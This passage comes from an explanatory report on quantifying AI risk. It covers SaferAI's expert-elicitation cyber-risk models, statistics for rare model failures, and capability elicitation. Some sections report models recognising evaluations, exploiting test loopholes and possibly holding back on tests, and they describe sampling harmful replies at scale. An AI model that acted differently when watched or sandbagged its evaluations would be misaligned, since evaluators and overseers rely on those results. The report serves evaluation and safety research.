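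The third step is to estimate the baseline, which is the risk when attackers have little or no help from AI. SaferAI used incident reports, police data and figures from security companies, then asked specialists to review the results. To test whether a reviewer was checking the numbers, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent him, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This is a good test that more teams could copy, though it involved only one reviewer and cannot show that the other nine probabilities were right.

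In the fourth step, the analysts choose a measurement of AI models to link to each part of the scenario. Trials that compare people working with and without AI would be better evidence than benchmarks, but they are expensive and go out of date with the next model. SaferAI therefore uses benchmarks that meet three main criteria. The tasks must be relevant to that part of the scenario, other researchers must accept the benchmark as meaningful, and the benchmark must be unsaturated, meaning that the best models still score well below the maximum. For simplicity, SaferAI also wants tasks that it can rank by difficulty.

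The fifth step is expert elicitation, a structured way of obtaining probability estimates from specialists. The analysts show each expert a benchmark task and ask how likely the attacker is to complete a given step if that is the hardest task the AI can solve reliably. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. As in PRA for AI, the experts then compare their reasons and revise their answers. The process takes weeks or months. For the ransom scenario, each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels of difficulty.

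Finally, the analysts combine the estimates with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each factor from its plausible range, multiplies the values and repeats this many thousands of times. The hospital shows why this is useful. Suppose its experts give these ranges, all invented:

| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a wrong dose | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 500 |
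| Wrong doses that the doctor misses | 1 in 20 | 1 in 4 |
| Missed errors that injure a patient | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |

At 182,500 letters a year, multiplying all the low values gives 0.05 injuries a year, and multiplying all the high values gives 4.6. That is 100 times as many, even though no single factor's high value is more than five times its low value. But all three factors are unlikely to be at their worst together. If they vary independently and each range covers 90% of the possibilities, the expected number of injuries would be between about 0.12 and 1.7 in nine in ten simulated years.

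Experts' estimates of the factors may not vary independently, because an expert who is pessimistic about one factor is often pessimistic about the rest. SaferAI allows for this by picking one expert at random for each round of the simulation and drawing every factor from that person's estimates. The results then range from consistently pessimistic to consistently optimistic.

### The 2025 pilot

Before SaferAI built the full method, it tried the elicitation on a single step. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which a criminal group attacks a large company. They asked experts only about the step in which the group creates and installs malicious software. The experts started from a 25% chance of success without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study.

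The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from security competitions. It records how long the fastest human team took to solve each task, which gives a rough measure of difficulty. The researchers chose five tasks that had taken between 7 and 330 minutes. For each one, the experts spent seven and a half minutes reading and making a first estimate, five minutes discussing it and two and a half minutes revising it. They worked in two groups, with colleagues from the same organisation split between them.

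The researchers invited 20 people, and 11 accepted. Two could not attend, and two left after the first hour. The researchers later excluded two more who had misunderstood the question. Only five people's estimates therefore count for the three hardest tasks, three in Group A and two in Group B. Their final estimates of the chance of success were:

| Hardest task the AI can solve (time of fastest human team) | Group A | Group B |
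|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 123 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 330 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

The best models of the time could reliably solve most tasks lasting up to about half an hour. Combining both groups, Murray and colleagues estimated a 30–35% chance of success with those models and a 40–65% chance with a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

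None of the five experts' final estimates for the hardest task fell within the second range, 40% to 65%. Three were above it and two were below it, so the range is a compromise that hides their disagreement.

The groups interpreted the tasks differently. Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve such hard problems would help them a great deal. They also thought the hardest tasks were close to real work. Group B saw the tasks as isolated puzzles, unlike a real attack, which involves many connected problems. They also thought few criminals would know how to get good work out of a model. One member of Group B admitted that they could not have solved the 244-minute task in four hours, but still settled on an estimate of 33%.

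Agreement within each group is weaker evidence than it looks, because members saw one another's estimates and talked before revising their own. One member of Group A raised an estimate for the 244-minute task from 40% to 55% after the other two had given 55% and 60%. It may be fairer to count the panel as two opinions, one per group, than as five.

The question was also vague. Participants asked how well the company defended itself and how long the criminals had, and they weren't sure whether the AI could solve the task every time or only once. Some felt pushed to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. The time measure was imperfect too. One expert lowered an estimate between the 42-minute and 123-minute tasks because they thought the second needed more patience but less creativity.

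### What ten percentage points are worth

If everything else stays the same, raising the probability of one step from 25% to 35% multiplies the expected loss by 35 ÷ 25, or 1.4. An expected loss of $100 million a year from one kind of attack would rise to $140 million. For an AI that could solve the 244-minute task, Group B's estimate of 33% would raise the loss to $132 million, and Group A's 55–60% would raise it to $220–240 million. A company deciding whether to release the model would get quite different advice from the two groups.

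The starting point matters as much as the number of points gained. Raising a step's success rate from 80% to 90% multiplies the loss by only 1.125. SaferAI doesn't ask its experts to estimate the effect of AI on steps with a baseline of 85% or more, because those steps have so little room to improve.

In practice, other factors will change too. A model that helps with one step will probably help with others and may attract new criminals. If it multiplies the chances of success at two steps by 1.4 each and the number of groups by 1.2, the expected loss rises by a factor of about 2.4. But the experts were told to assume that the criminals had full access to the model's abilities. If the developer's safeguards stopped half of the criminals from getting any help, the increase would be smaller.

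### Is Cybench still hard enough?

GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024. By October 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the 37 tasks that the company ran. It solved about 99% of the tasks that took the fastest people under 21 minutes, half of those that took 21 to 90 minutes, and 14% of the longer ones. Cybench still met SaferAI's rule against saturated tests, but its easiest tasks could no longer distinguish between good models.

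Cybench probably fails the rule now. The top score more than quadrupled in those 17 months, and more than a year has passed since. OpenAI's models also hacked Hugging Face, which suggests that they can do more than solve competition puzzles. This is an inference from the trend and one incident, so anyone using Cybench in a risk assessment should look up the latest score first.

If models have reached the top of the benchmark, the pilot's 30–35% applies to models that have since been overtaken. The relevant estimates are those at the bottom of the table, on which the experts disagreed most. An even better model would get the same estimates, because the benchmark has no harder task to ask the experts about. SaferAI would have to choose another benchmark and consult its experts again. Jackson and colleagues see promise in more open-ended tests that come closer to real conditions, such as the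 UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges. These might also satisfy Group B, who doubted that isolated puzzles show much.

### Nine scenarios, one human panel

The companion study used Cybench together with BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards to the people who found them. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated yearly harm was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without it, and higher still with an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from AI bringing in more attackers, and in others from AI making each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging.

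Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced most of these estimates. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and the nine who accepted had time for only one scenario, the ransom attacks on smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team asked the model to play five different cybersecurity experts, then had one human specialist look for implausible answers.

For the scenario that both panels estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts'. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When each panel's estimates were multiplied together, the human panel's increase in total risk was in places more than ten times as large as the simulated panel's. The simulated panel may have underestimated the risk or the human panel overestimated it, and nobody has the data to tell which. Jackson and colleagues also worry that analysts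 are using a language model to judge the danger of language models.

In the remaining two scenarios, spying by a leading state and ransom attacks on large companies, the estimated harm went down. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder such skilled attackers, but part of the decrease came from how they expressed their uncertainty. For quantities, SaferAI calculates the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. Suppose the baseline for some quantity has a most likely value of 10 and a range of 5 to 100, which gives an average of 24. If a simulated expert keeps 10 as the most likely value but gives a range of 5 to 20, the average drops to 11 and the estimated harm more than halves.

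The largest increase was in phishing by amateurs, because the simulated experts thought AI would help write personalized messages and collect information about victims. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had used phishing as their example of an ability that seemed to make little difference. The two papers cover different years, so both could be right. Lukošiūtė and Swanda, whose criticism was of people who stop at the capability score, both took part in SaferAI's pilot, and Swanda co-wrote the companion study.

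SaferAI's equation formally addresses that complaint by including terms for frequency and damage, but the evidence used to estimate them is limited. The team used BountyBench to estimate the number of attackers, but some of the experts said that the main barrier to joining this kind of crime is getting accepted by an established network. A model that is better at finding software flaws doesn't remove that barrier. The team used Cybench to estimate the size of the ransom, while noting that Cybench performance and ransom size are probably not closely related.

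Converting a score into a level of ability also required a rough approximation. The experts' question assumes that a model can solve every task up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it. The best result on BountyBench came from an OpenAI system that found five flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. The team added up these ranks and treated the result as equivalent to solving the 14 easiest tasks, though the system had solved only two of those. Models often have uneven abilities like this, so the same problem would arise with most benchmarks.

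### When one cause affects several steps

Multiplying factors works only if each one allows for the others. Suppose half the hospital's days are quiet and half are busy, with the same number of letters on each. On busy days staff type more confusing notes, and doctors have less time to check the drafts:

| | Drafts with a wrong dose | Wrong doses the doctor misses | Wrong letters sent, per 10,000 |
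|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 0.2 in 1,000 | 2% | 0.04 |
| Busy day | 1.8 in 1,000 | 18% | 3.24 |
| Average | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1.64 |

The true figure is 1.64 wrong letters in 10,000, or 30 a year. Multiplying the two averages gives 1 in 10,000, or 18 a year, which is too low because the errors are most common when the doctors are least able to catch them.

A Bayesian network can represent this. The analyst draws a box for each uncertain event and arrows from causes to effects. Each box has a table that gives the event's probabilities for every combination of its causes. Here, "busy day" would have one arrow to "wrong dose in the draft" and another to "doctor misses it". When the analyst learns that today is busy, for example, the network gives revised probabilities for everything else. The analyst can also use it to find safeguards that take less time. If pharmacists checked letters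 only on busy days, they would see almost 99% of the wrong ones in half the working time.

SaferAI already uses a simple Bayesian network for its calculations, in which each step depends on the benchmark score and the previous step. Jackson and colleagues compare this with a more ambitious version that Jackson had proposed earlier. Its designers start from the causes that connect the whole system and include the defenders' safeguards as separate nodes. They want to determine whether the probability of serious harm has crossed a threshold that requires action. SaferAI's approach follows particular attacks in more detail, so it shows more clearly which step AI has made easier.

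The larger network has its own drawbacks. A yes-or-no event with three yes-or-no causes needs a table of eight probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Someone has to supply these numbers, and for attacks that have never happened they can only be judgements. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a standard network can't show attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

Ten factors have 45 pairs, and most current risk models treat every pair as independent. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified for AI, because an AI model that gets better at one step of an attack usually gets better at others too. Estimates are also related when they depend on the same benchmark score. If testers failed to bring out an AI model's full ability, every estimate that depends on its score will be too low.

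### Are the numbers falsely precise?

The companion study's results for ransom attacks on smaller companies are easy to criticize. With the AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' estimates imply a most likely yearly loss of about $103 million, but the middle 90% of the results run from $9 million to $1.7 billion, a factor of about 200. The study found an increase in the average loss, which a few very large losses can pull up. The most likely loss, however, is almost the same as the $102 million calculated without AI, so someone who saw only those two figures would conclude that AI had made no difference.

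Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. At a workshop that Jackson and colleagues held with 22 experts, participants were sceptical of adding more detail to such risk models, because it can create a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. People also tend to leave out the error bars when they take a dollar estimate from a technical report to a board meeting.

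SaferAI replies that vague words are worse. Almost any outcome is consistent with the claim that AI will "significantly" increase the damage from an attack. But if an assessor predicts a tenfold increase and reported damage barely changes, the estimate was clearly wrong, and the team can check the factors to find the error. Numbers also help people locate a disagreement before there are any outcomes. In the pilot, both groups might have agreed on the phrase "meaningful assistance", but the gap between 33% and 60% led them to discover that they disagreed about whether competition puzzles resemble real attacks.

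This reply is right in principle, but someone has to make the corrections, and small effects will be hard to see. According to surveys by the security company Sophos, the average ransom payment rose 2.6-fold in one year and halved in a later one. A 1.4-fold increase would not be noticeable among swings of that size. Attackers, defenders and AI models are also changing at the same time, so even a large rise would be hard to attribute to one model. As more criminals use AI without anyone noticing, it will become harder to say what would have happened without it.

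Jackson and colleagues describe a deeper problem with the rarest and worst outcomes, which is that analysts have no past cases to check their estimates against. Insurers can check a flood model against records of floods, but no such records exist for an AI catastrophe that has never happened, and risk assessment is meant to prevent the event that would supply them. Analysts can still test how much an estimate changes when they vary an assumption, or compare several risk models built on different assumptions. These checks can expose a fragile estimate, but models that share the same mistake will still agree.

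The workshop's participants also suggested treating many current estimates as lower bounds, since analysts cover only some of the ways harm could occur. That is reasonable for total risk if the estimates for the chosen scenarios are not too high. They may be, because some of the pilot's experts felt upward pressure on their estimates.

How precise an estimate needs to be depends on its use. Two risk models might estimate yearly damage at $50 million and $500 million and still rank two safeguards in the same order by how much harm they would prevent. A security team could act on that ranking, but a regulator enforcing a $100 million limit would first need to know which estimate was closer to the truth. On present evidence, SaferAI's estimates are good enough to show where experts disagree and which measurement would help most, but too uncertain to use in deciding whether a model is safe to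 release.

SaferAI has proposed two ways to make its estimates easier to check. One is to publish predictions before a trial that compares people with and without AI, then compare those predictions with the results. The other is to look for predicted effects that are large enough to detect easily. For example, one of its risk models predicts that the average criminal group will carry out substantially more ransom attacks of a particular kind once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Companies that track these groups should be able to see that increase.

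The hospital can correct its figures much sooner. If it expects 18 wrong letters a year and an audit finds 15 in the first six months, it has good reason to think one of its factors is wrong. It can then replace its guesses with measurements.

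## What can testing say about failures nobody has seen?

An audit can correct the hospital's estimate of wrong doses because pharmacists can recognize a wrong dose and will find some if they read enough letters. It helps less with a failure that never turns up. The hospital may know about the failure, but it may be too rare to appear in a test, or the graders may not be looking for it. When the concern is how a model could help a criminal, the testers may have failed to elicit an ability the model has. Statistical methods can help a lot with rare failures, less with failures that graders overlook, and very little with hidden abilities.

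### No serious errors in 600 letters

Suppose pharmacists check 600 draft letters and find no serious errors. An assistant that makes one serious error in every 1,000 letters would pass this test more often than not, so the hospital still needs to know how high the error rate could be.

Let p be the chance of a serious error in one letter. The chance of a clean letter is 1 − p, and the chance of n clean letters in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would make the clean run less than 5% likely. The highest value they cannot rule out is the one for which

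(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a test of 600 letters finds no serious errors, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the error rate at 3 ÷ 600, or 0.5%, with 95% confidence. At 500 letters a day, there could still be up to 2.5 serious errors a day on average.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported no complications from a new technique, and applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. No patient in these series had lost a limb or died because the surgeon damaged a major blood vessel, yet the upper limits on the true rate ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100. The true rates may have been far lower, but the smaller series had too few patients to show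 it.

The number of letters grows quickly as the target gets stricter. The last column assumes that a pharmacist takes three minutes over each letter.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean letters needed | Time at 500 letters a day | Pharmacist hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 600 | Just over a day | 30 |
| 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 3 days | 75 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60 days | 1,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 600 days | 15,000 |

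The hospital can afford the second row, which is the limit it set for wrong doses of high-risk drugs. If it wants a test that the assistant can still pass after one error, it needs about 2,370 letters instead of 1,500. The last row is out of reach for most hospitals. Even a very large test leaves some doubt: *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which tested models on school mathematics, gives an upper limit of 5.3 failures in a million where a million runs produced none. (The figure is 5.3 and not 3 because it corresponds to a stricter confidence level, 99.5%.)

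Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a clean run is likely to last. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the software, they calculated that

chance of surviving a further time t = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the length of the clean run so far. After 600 clean letters, the odds of another 600 are only even, and the chance of a clean year of 182,500 letters is about 0.3%. The hospital does know something about its assistant, so its odds may be better. But Littlewood and Strigini showed that an observer who wants to claim very high reliability after a short test has to believe most of it beforehand, and that belief needs evidence of its own.

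### What the rule assumes

The rule of three applies only if the test letters resemble the letters the assistant will write in use. Finding no failures in letters for surgical patients is poor evidence about letters for rheumatology patients, who are more likely to take methotrexate.

Each letter must also be an independent trial. Suppose the 600 letters come from 12 wards, each with its own shorthand, and the assistant fails only when it misreads a ward's shorthand. The hospital has then tested only 12 kinds of shorthand, so the upper limit is 22% of wards. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) is similar, with 9,000 replies from each model to only 90 prompts. The repetition gives a good measure of how much the replies to each prompt vary by chance, but little information about prompts that weren't tested.

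Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming tests are independent can make an assessment extremely optimistic. If failures come in clusters, software that fails too often can still easily get through a long test without a failure. In a related paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they report that a test run with no failures sometimes justifies less confidence than a run with a few. This can happen because a few scattered failures are evidence against clustering.

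The 0.5% limit for 600 letters also holds only if the pharmacists grading them catch every serious error. If they notice only 80%, the limit rises to about 0.6%. That correction is small, but it applies only if they miss errors at random. If they never check whether a medicine belongs to the patient's husband, 600 clean letters put no limit on how often that error occurs.

Finally, the assistant must stay the same. If engineers find an error and rewrite the instructions, the earlier clean letters came from a different system. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failure gives confidence that it hasn't.

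Repairs also bring diminishing returns. Testers tend to find the common faults first, so the ones that remain are harder to find and each matter less. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system. To reach an average of 289 units of running time between failures, testers had to run it for 22 times that long, and to reach 1,054 units, 70 times that long. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

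### Making rare errors common

Researchers can estimate some rare failure rates without checking hundreds of thousands of outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful replies more often. They corrected for this when counting failures. For example, a harmful reply that the alteration made 1,000 times as likely counted as a thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

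Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start with two versions of a model, one from before safety training and one from after. They reverse the training's change to the model's word probabilities, and keep going until failures are common enough to count. From about 1,000 labelled outputs, they work back to the failure rate in the safety-trained model. They could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

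Accuracy to within a factor of three is good enough for most decisions about a rate that could otherwise be anything below 1 in 1,000. But the hospital could use these methods only if its supplier gave it access to the model's word probabilities. For ALE, it would need that access for two versions of the model. Someone also has to define the failure first. The choice of prompts still matters, because Angell and colleagues found that an innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

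### Forecasting from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how a model will behave across many more prompts than a developer can test. A model may refuse a dangerous request when a tester makes it once, but comply once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers call this chance of compliance the prompt's elicitation probability. Testers can calculate it from the model's word probabilities or estimate it by sending the same prompt many times, so they learn something from each prompt even if they never see a bad reply.

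Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. To forecast how high these probabilities will go, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They take the ten highest scores in the test and plot each one against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. The points often lie close to a straight line, which the researchers extend to rarer prompts.

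Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts and gets the results in the first two rows below. The other two rows are extrapolated by extending the line through those results. All the figures are invented.

| How rare the prompt is | Chance that it gets a bad reply |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |

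The number of zeros halves at each step, which gives a straight line on the converted scale. A developer who asked for one reply to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. With 100,000 prompts, the developer should expect one of them to get a bad reply in about one of every ten attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 prompts for each. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base models. In most experiments they counted only one fixed sentence of harmful instructions, because calculating its probability takes little compute. A model could give the same instructions in other words, so they also ran a smaller experiment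 that counted any reply with a keyword that signaled such instructions. In 75% of cases in that experiment, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

In the step from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts of the highest probability were that close, and 34% were too low. The average error was a factor of about 50. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that were off by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of roughly 3,000 or more on average. Many of those forecasts probably concerned tiny probabilities, where an error that large makes little practical difference.

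The researchers never forecast for more than 1,000 times as many prompts as they tested, because checking a forecast for billions of prompts would cost too much. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail.

The forecast can be badly wrong even without attackers. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They explain that the method needs a tail that stays straight on the converted scale and a test set that includes the most dangerous kinds of prompt. If the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt, the line describes only the others. They propose training the model so that its worst failures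 are easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

The hospital could use the near misses without relying on the long-range forecast. For each of 1,000 records that mention methotrexate, it could measure the chance that the assistant writes "daily" for a weekly dose. Even if all 1,000 drafts are correct, one record might show a 3% chance of the error. A pharmacist could read that record, find an odd abbreviation, and look for it in other records. This works only because the hospital already knows which error to look for.

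### How often will the next failure be new?

When graders write down everything that seems wrong, they can also estimate how much they have yet to see. Suppose the hospital has logged 200 failures, large and small, and sorted them into types. Some types have occurred dozens of times, and 14 have occurred once. The chance that the next failure will be of a new type is roughly

types seen once ÷ all failures seen = 14 ÷ 200 = 7%

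*STADS* (2018) applies the Good–Turing estimate to software testing. It reports that the statistician I. J. Good credited the method to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma code.

The estimate works because the next failure is in almost the same position as a report drawn at random from the 200. The drawn report's type is missing from the other 199 only if it is one of the 14 reports whose type occurred once, and the chance of that is 14 in 200. The chance that the next failure is of a new type is therefore about the same. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls the quantity being estimated the "missing" probability mass, which is the total probability of types not yet in the sample.

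If the assistant produces five failures a day, the hospital should expect a new type about every three days. This estimate is useful for judging whether the list of failure modes is complete. It doesn't show how many types remain, since the 7% could be one fairly common type or a hundred very rare ones. It also doesn't show how serious they are, because the next new failure might be a missing comma or a drug that kills the patient.

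An estimate from 200 failures is also rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a formula that bounds the error, whatever the true mix of failure types. With 200 failures, the bound at 95% confidence is 36 percentage points, so the guaranteed range is 0% to 43%. The actual error will usually be much smaller, but the hospital would need more than 10,000 failures to guarantee an estimate within five points.

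The estimate breaks down in several situations:

- **The graders change the headings.** If they merge the types into ten broad ones, such as "wrong medicine", perhaps none will have occurred only once. The estimate drops to zero, though the assistant is just as likely to surprise them.
- **The assistant or its work changes.** Failures of the old model on the old wards may not resemble those of a new model or a new ward.
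- **Failures arrive in clusters.** Thirty copies of one error from a single bad afternoon increase the total without adding much information, which makes the estimate too low.
- **Nobody records the failure.** If graders tick boxes for dose, omission and identity, they will never log an insulting tone, so it cannot count as a type seen once.

The last of these is the most serious, because it is the problem the hospital wanted to solve. Good–Turing covers only failures the graders would recognise if they saw them. The hospital can extend the estimate to more failures by having some graders read whole letters without a checklist and note anything odd. OpenAI's testers did something like this with GPT-4o when they said its behaviour felt slightly off.

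The method also works on the inputs. *STADS* uses it in fuzzing, where testers feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and record each new kind of behaviour. If the testers have found no error so far, the chance that the next input exposes one is at most the chance that it produces a new behaviour. If 30 of the hospital's 600 records had a layout that occurred only once, about 5% of future records will have a layout nobody has tested. That 5% covers both unknown cells in the ISO 21448 grid. Most of the letters for those records may be fine, but the hospital could have a pharmacist read them.

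### What 499 incidents can add

A hospital can also learn of failures it has not thought of from other people's accidents. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covers 499 publicly reported incidents collected from two databases. Two of the researchers classified each incident by the harm, who suffered it and which failures contributed. They started from published lists and revised them as they read.

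They ended up with 14 failure modes. An incident could have several, so the counts below overlap.

| Failure mode | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud or fake pornography | 198 |
| Problems with the collection and use of training data | 86 |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use | 80 |
| Hallucination (false claims presented as fact) | 56 |
| Improper use, such as professional work without a proper review | 23 |
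| A plausible use that the developer had not anticipated | 6 |

In all, 301 incidents involved a failure in how people used the system, and most incidents harmed someone who had not used it. A developer who tests only the model's answers would miss much of this. The court cases are probably the closest parallel to the hospital. Lawyers had submitted false information written by AI, and Li and colleagues labeled these cases as both hallucination and improper use, because the harm required a false statement and a person who failed to check it. Both labels would also apply to the doctor who signs without reading.

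They also found one harm missing from the earlier lists they reviewed. Several magazines received so many poor AI-written stories that they closed their online submission forms. Li and colleagues call this harm "overburdening ecosystems", and it accounts for 26 incidents. No test of a model's output would have revealed it, because each story did little damage by itself. The problem was the number of stories that a few editors had to read.

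Their counts also show that Good–Turing estimates depend heavily on how finely researchers categorize incidents. Twelve kinds of harm appear only once among about 800 harm labels, so the estimated chance that the next reported harm will be of a new kind is 1.5%. None of the 14 failure modes appears only once, so the estimated chance of a new failure mode is zero. Both estimates come from the same incidents, but the researchers sorted harms more finely than failure modes.

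Neither figure is very reassuring, because the databases are not a random sample. Li and colleagues warn that the public hears about sensational cases such as deepfakes, while companies have little reason to report problems they find in their own tests. The databases also define an incident as a single event, so they tend to leave out damage that builds up slowly. If a doctor gradually stopped checking drafts, the databases would not record it until a patient was harmed and someone traced the harm to the unchecked drafts. The hospital can use the databases for ideas, but it shouldn't treat their counts as rates.

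### Why a failed task proves so little

A test score is a lower bound on a model's capability, because a model that fails a task might complete it with different instructions, different tools or more attempts. Repeating the test with the same instructions and tools does not solve this. If a model fails all 600 attempts with a badly worded request, the rule of three puts its success rate with that request below about 0.5% at 95% confidence, but someone else may find a request that works better.

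Capability elicitation means trying to close this gap with better prompts, more attempts, extra tools or further training. The gap can be very large, as it was on the drone missions in *AeroGen*.

Angell and colleagues measured the effect of repeated attempts alone. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models, using no tricks to get around the models' safety training. For each request, they first took the single reply each model gives when it always picks the likeliest next word, then took 10,000 random samples. The figures are the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply.

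| Model | One reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A tester who took only one reply would have rated the second and third models equally safe, and both much closer to Phi-4 than they are. But the result shows whether the models comply, not how capable they are, since a model can comply with a request for bomb-making instructions and get the chemistry wrong.

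Mistakes by the automatic judge may also explain part of the increase. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, a request with 10,000 harmless replies would have a 63% chance of at least one flag. The judge seems to have been more accurate than this, at least on Olmo's replies, because with that error rate it would have flagged far more than 17.9% of the requests.

Refusals can also hide an ability, as they did with Fable 5's answers to science questions. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should test both the version they release and a version that refuses nothing. They note that Meta described some of its tests as running "without guardrails", although the models still refused some requests. They add that testing even a version with no refusals gives only a lower bound on a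 model's abilities, since testers cannot always bring out everything it can do.

Testers can strengthen a claim that a model lacks an ability by reporting how they tried to draw it out and how much each method raised the score. If the last three methods added nothing, that is some evidence that the score is near the highest the model can reach. If the score was still rising when the testing budget ran out, a developer needs a wide safety margin or a different argument.

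### Tests that a model can recognise

All these inferences assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. They concluded that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

The effect on the rule of three is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a model recognises a share r of the test letters as tests and makes no serious errors in those. Only the remaining letters show how it behaves in use, so the upper limit becomes

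p ≈ 3 ÷ (n × (1 − r))

| Share of 600 test letters that the model recognises | Upper limit on serious errors in use |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% |
| 90% | 5% |
| 99% | 50% |
| All | No limit |

Nobody knows r for a particular model and test, and it may be higher when the test looks artificial. If the model recognises 90% of the letters, the hospital can compensate by using ten times as many, but if it recognises them all, no number is enough. Forecasts from near misses have the same problem, because the probabilities testers measure may differ from those in use.

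The problem is worse for capabilities. A model that recognises a test might do badly on it, so a tester who tries 20 different prompts may get 20 failures for the same reason. The failures would look like strong evidence of inability, but they would not be independent.

The hospital can check its assistant fairly easily, even though it has no particular reason to suspect it of holding back in the formal test. It can audit a random sample of drafts the assistant has already written during ordinary work. If the error rate is well above the rate in the formal test, the test was misleading, whatever the cause. But a developer who wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon cannot wait for examples from ordinary use.

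## How do developers and regulators turn evaluations into decisions?

Developers have to decide whether to release a model even though tests leave doubt about what it can do. Most leading AI companies use capability thresholds to make this decision. A company names a dangerous ability, decides in advance which safeguards a model with that ability would need, and tests each new model for the ability. If a model has it, the company must put the safeguards in place or hold the model back.

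In 2023 the British government described this approach in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* and added that companies should be prepared to pause development if the safeguards are not ready. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated frameworks for managing such risks.

The developer uses these thresholds to identify when a model is too good at something like breaking into computers, whereas the hospital uses its acceptance levels to check that its assistant is good enough at copying doses.

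### Where to draw the line

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers of ability for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the second tier if it meaningfully helps a novice (someone with a basic technical background) create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI compares this help with the tools available in 2021.

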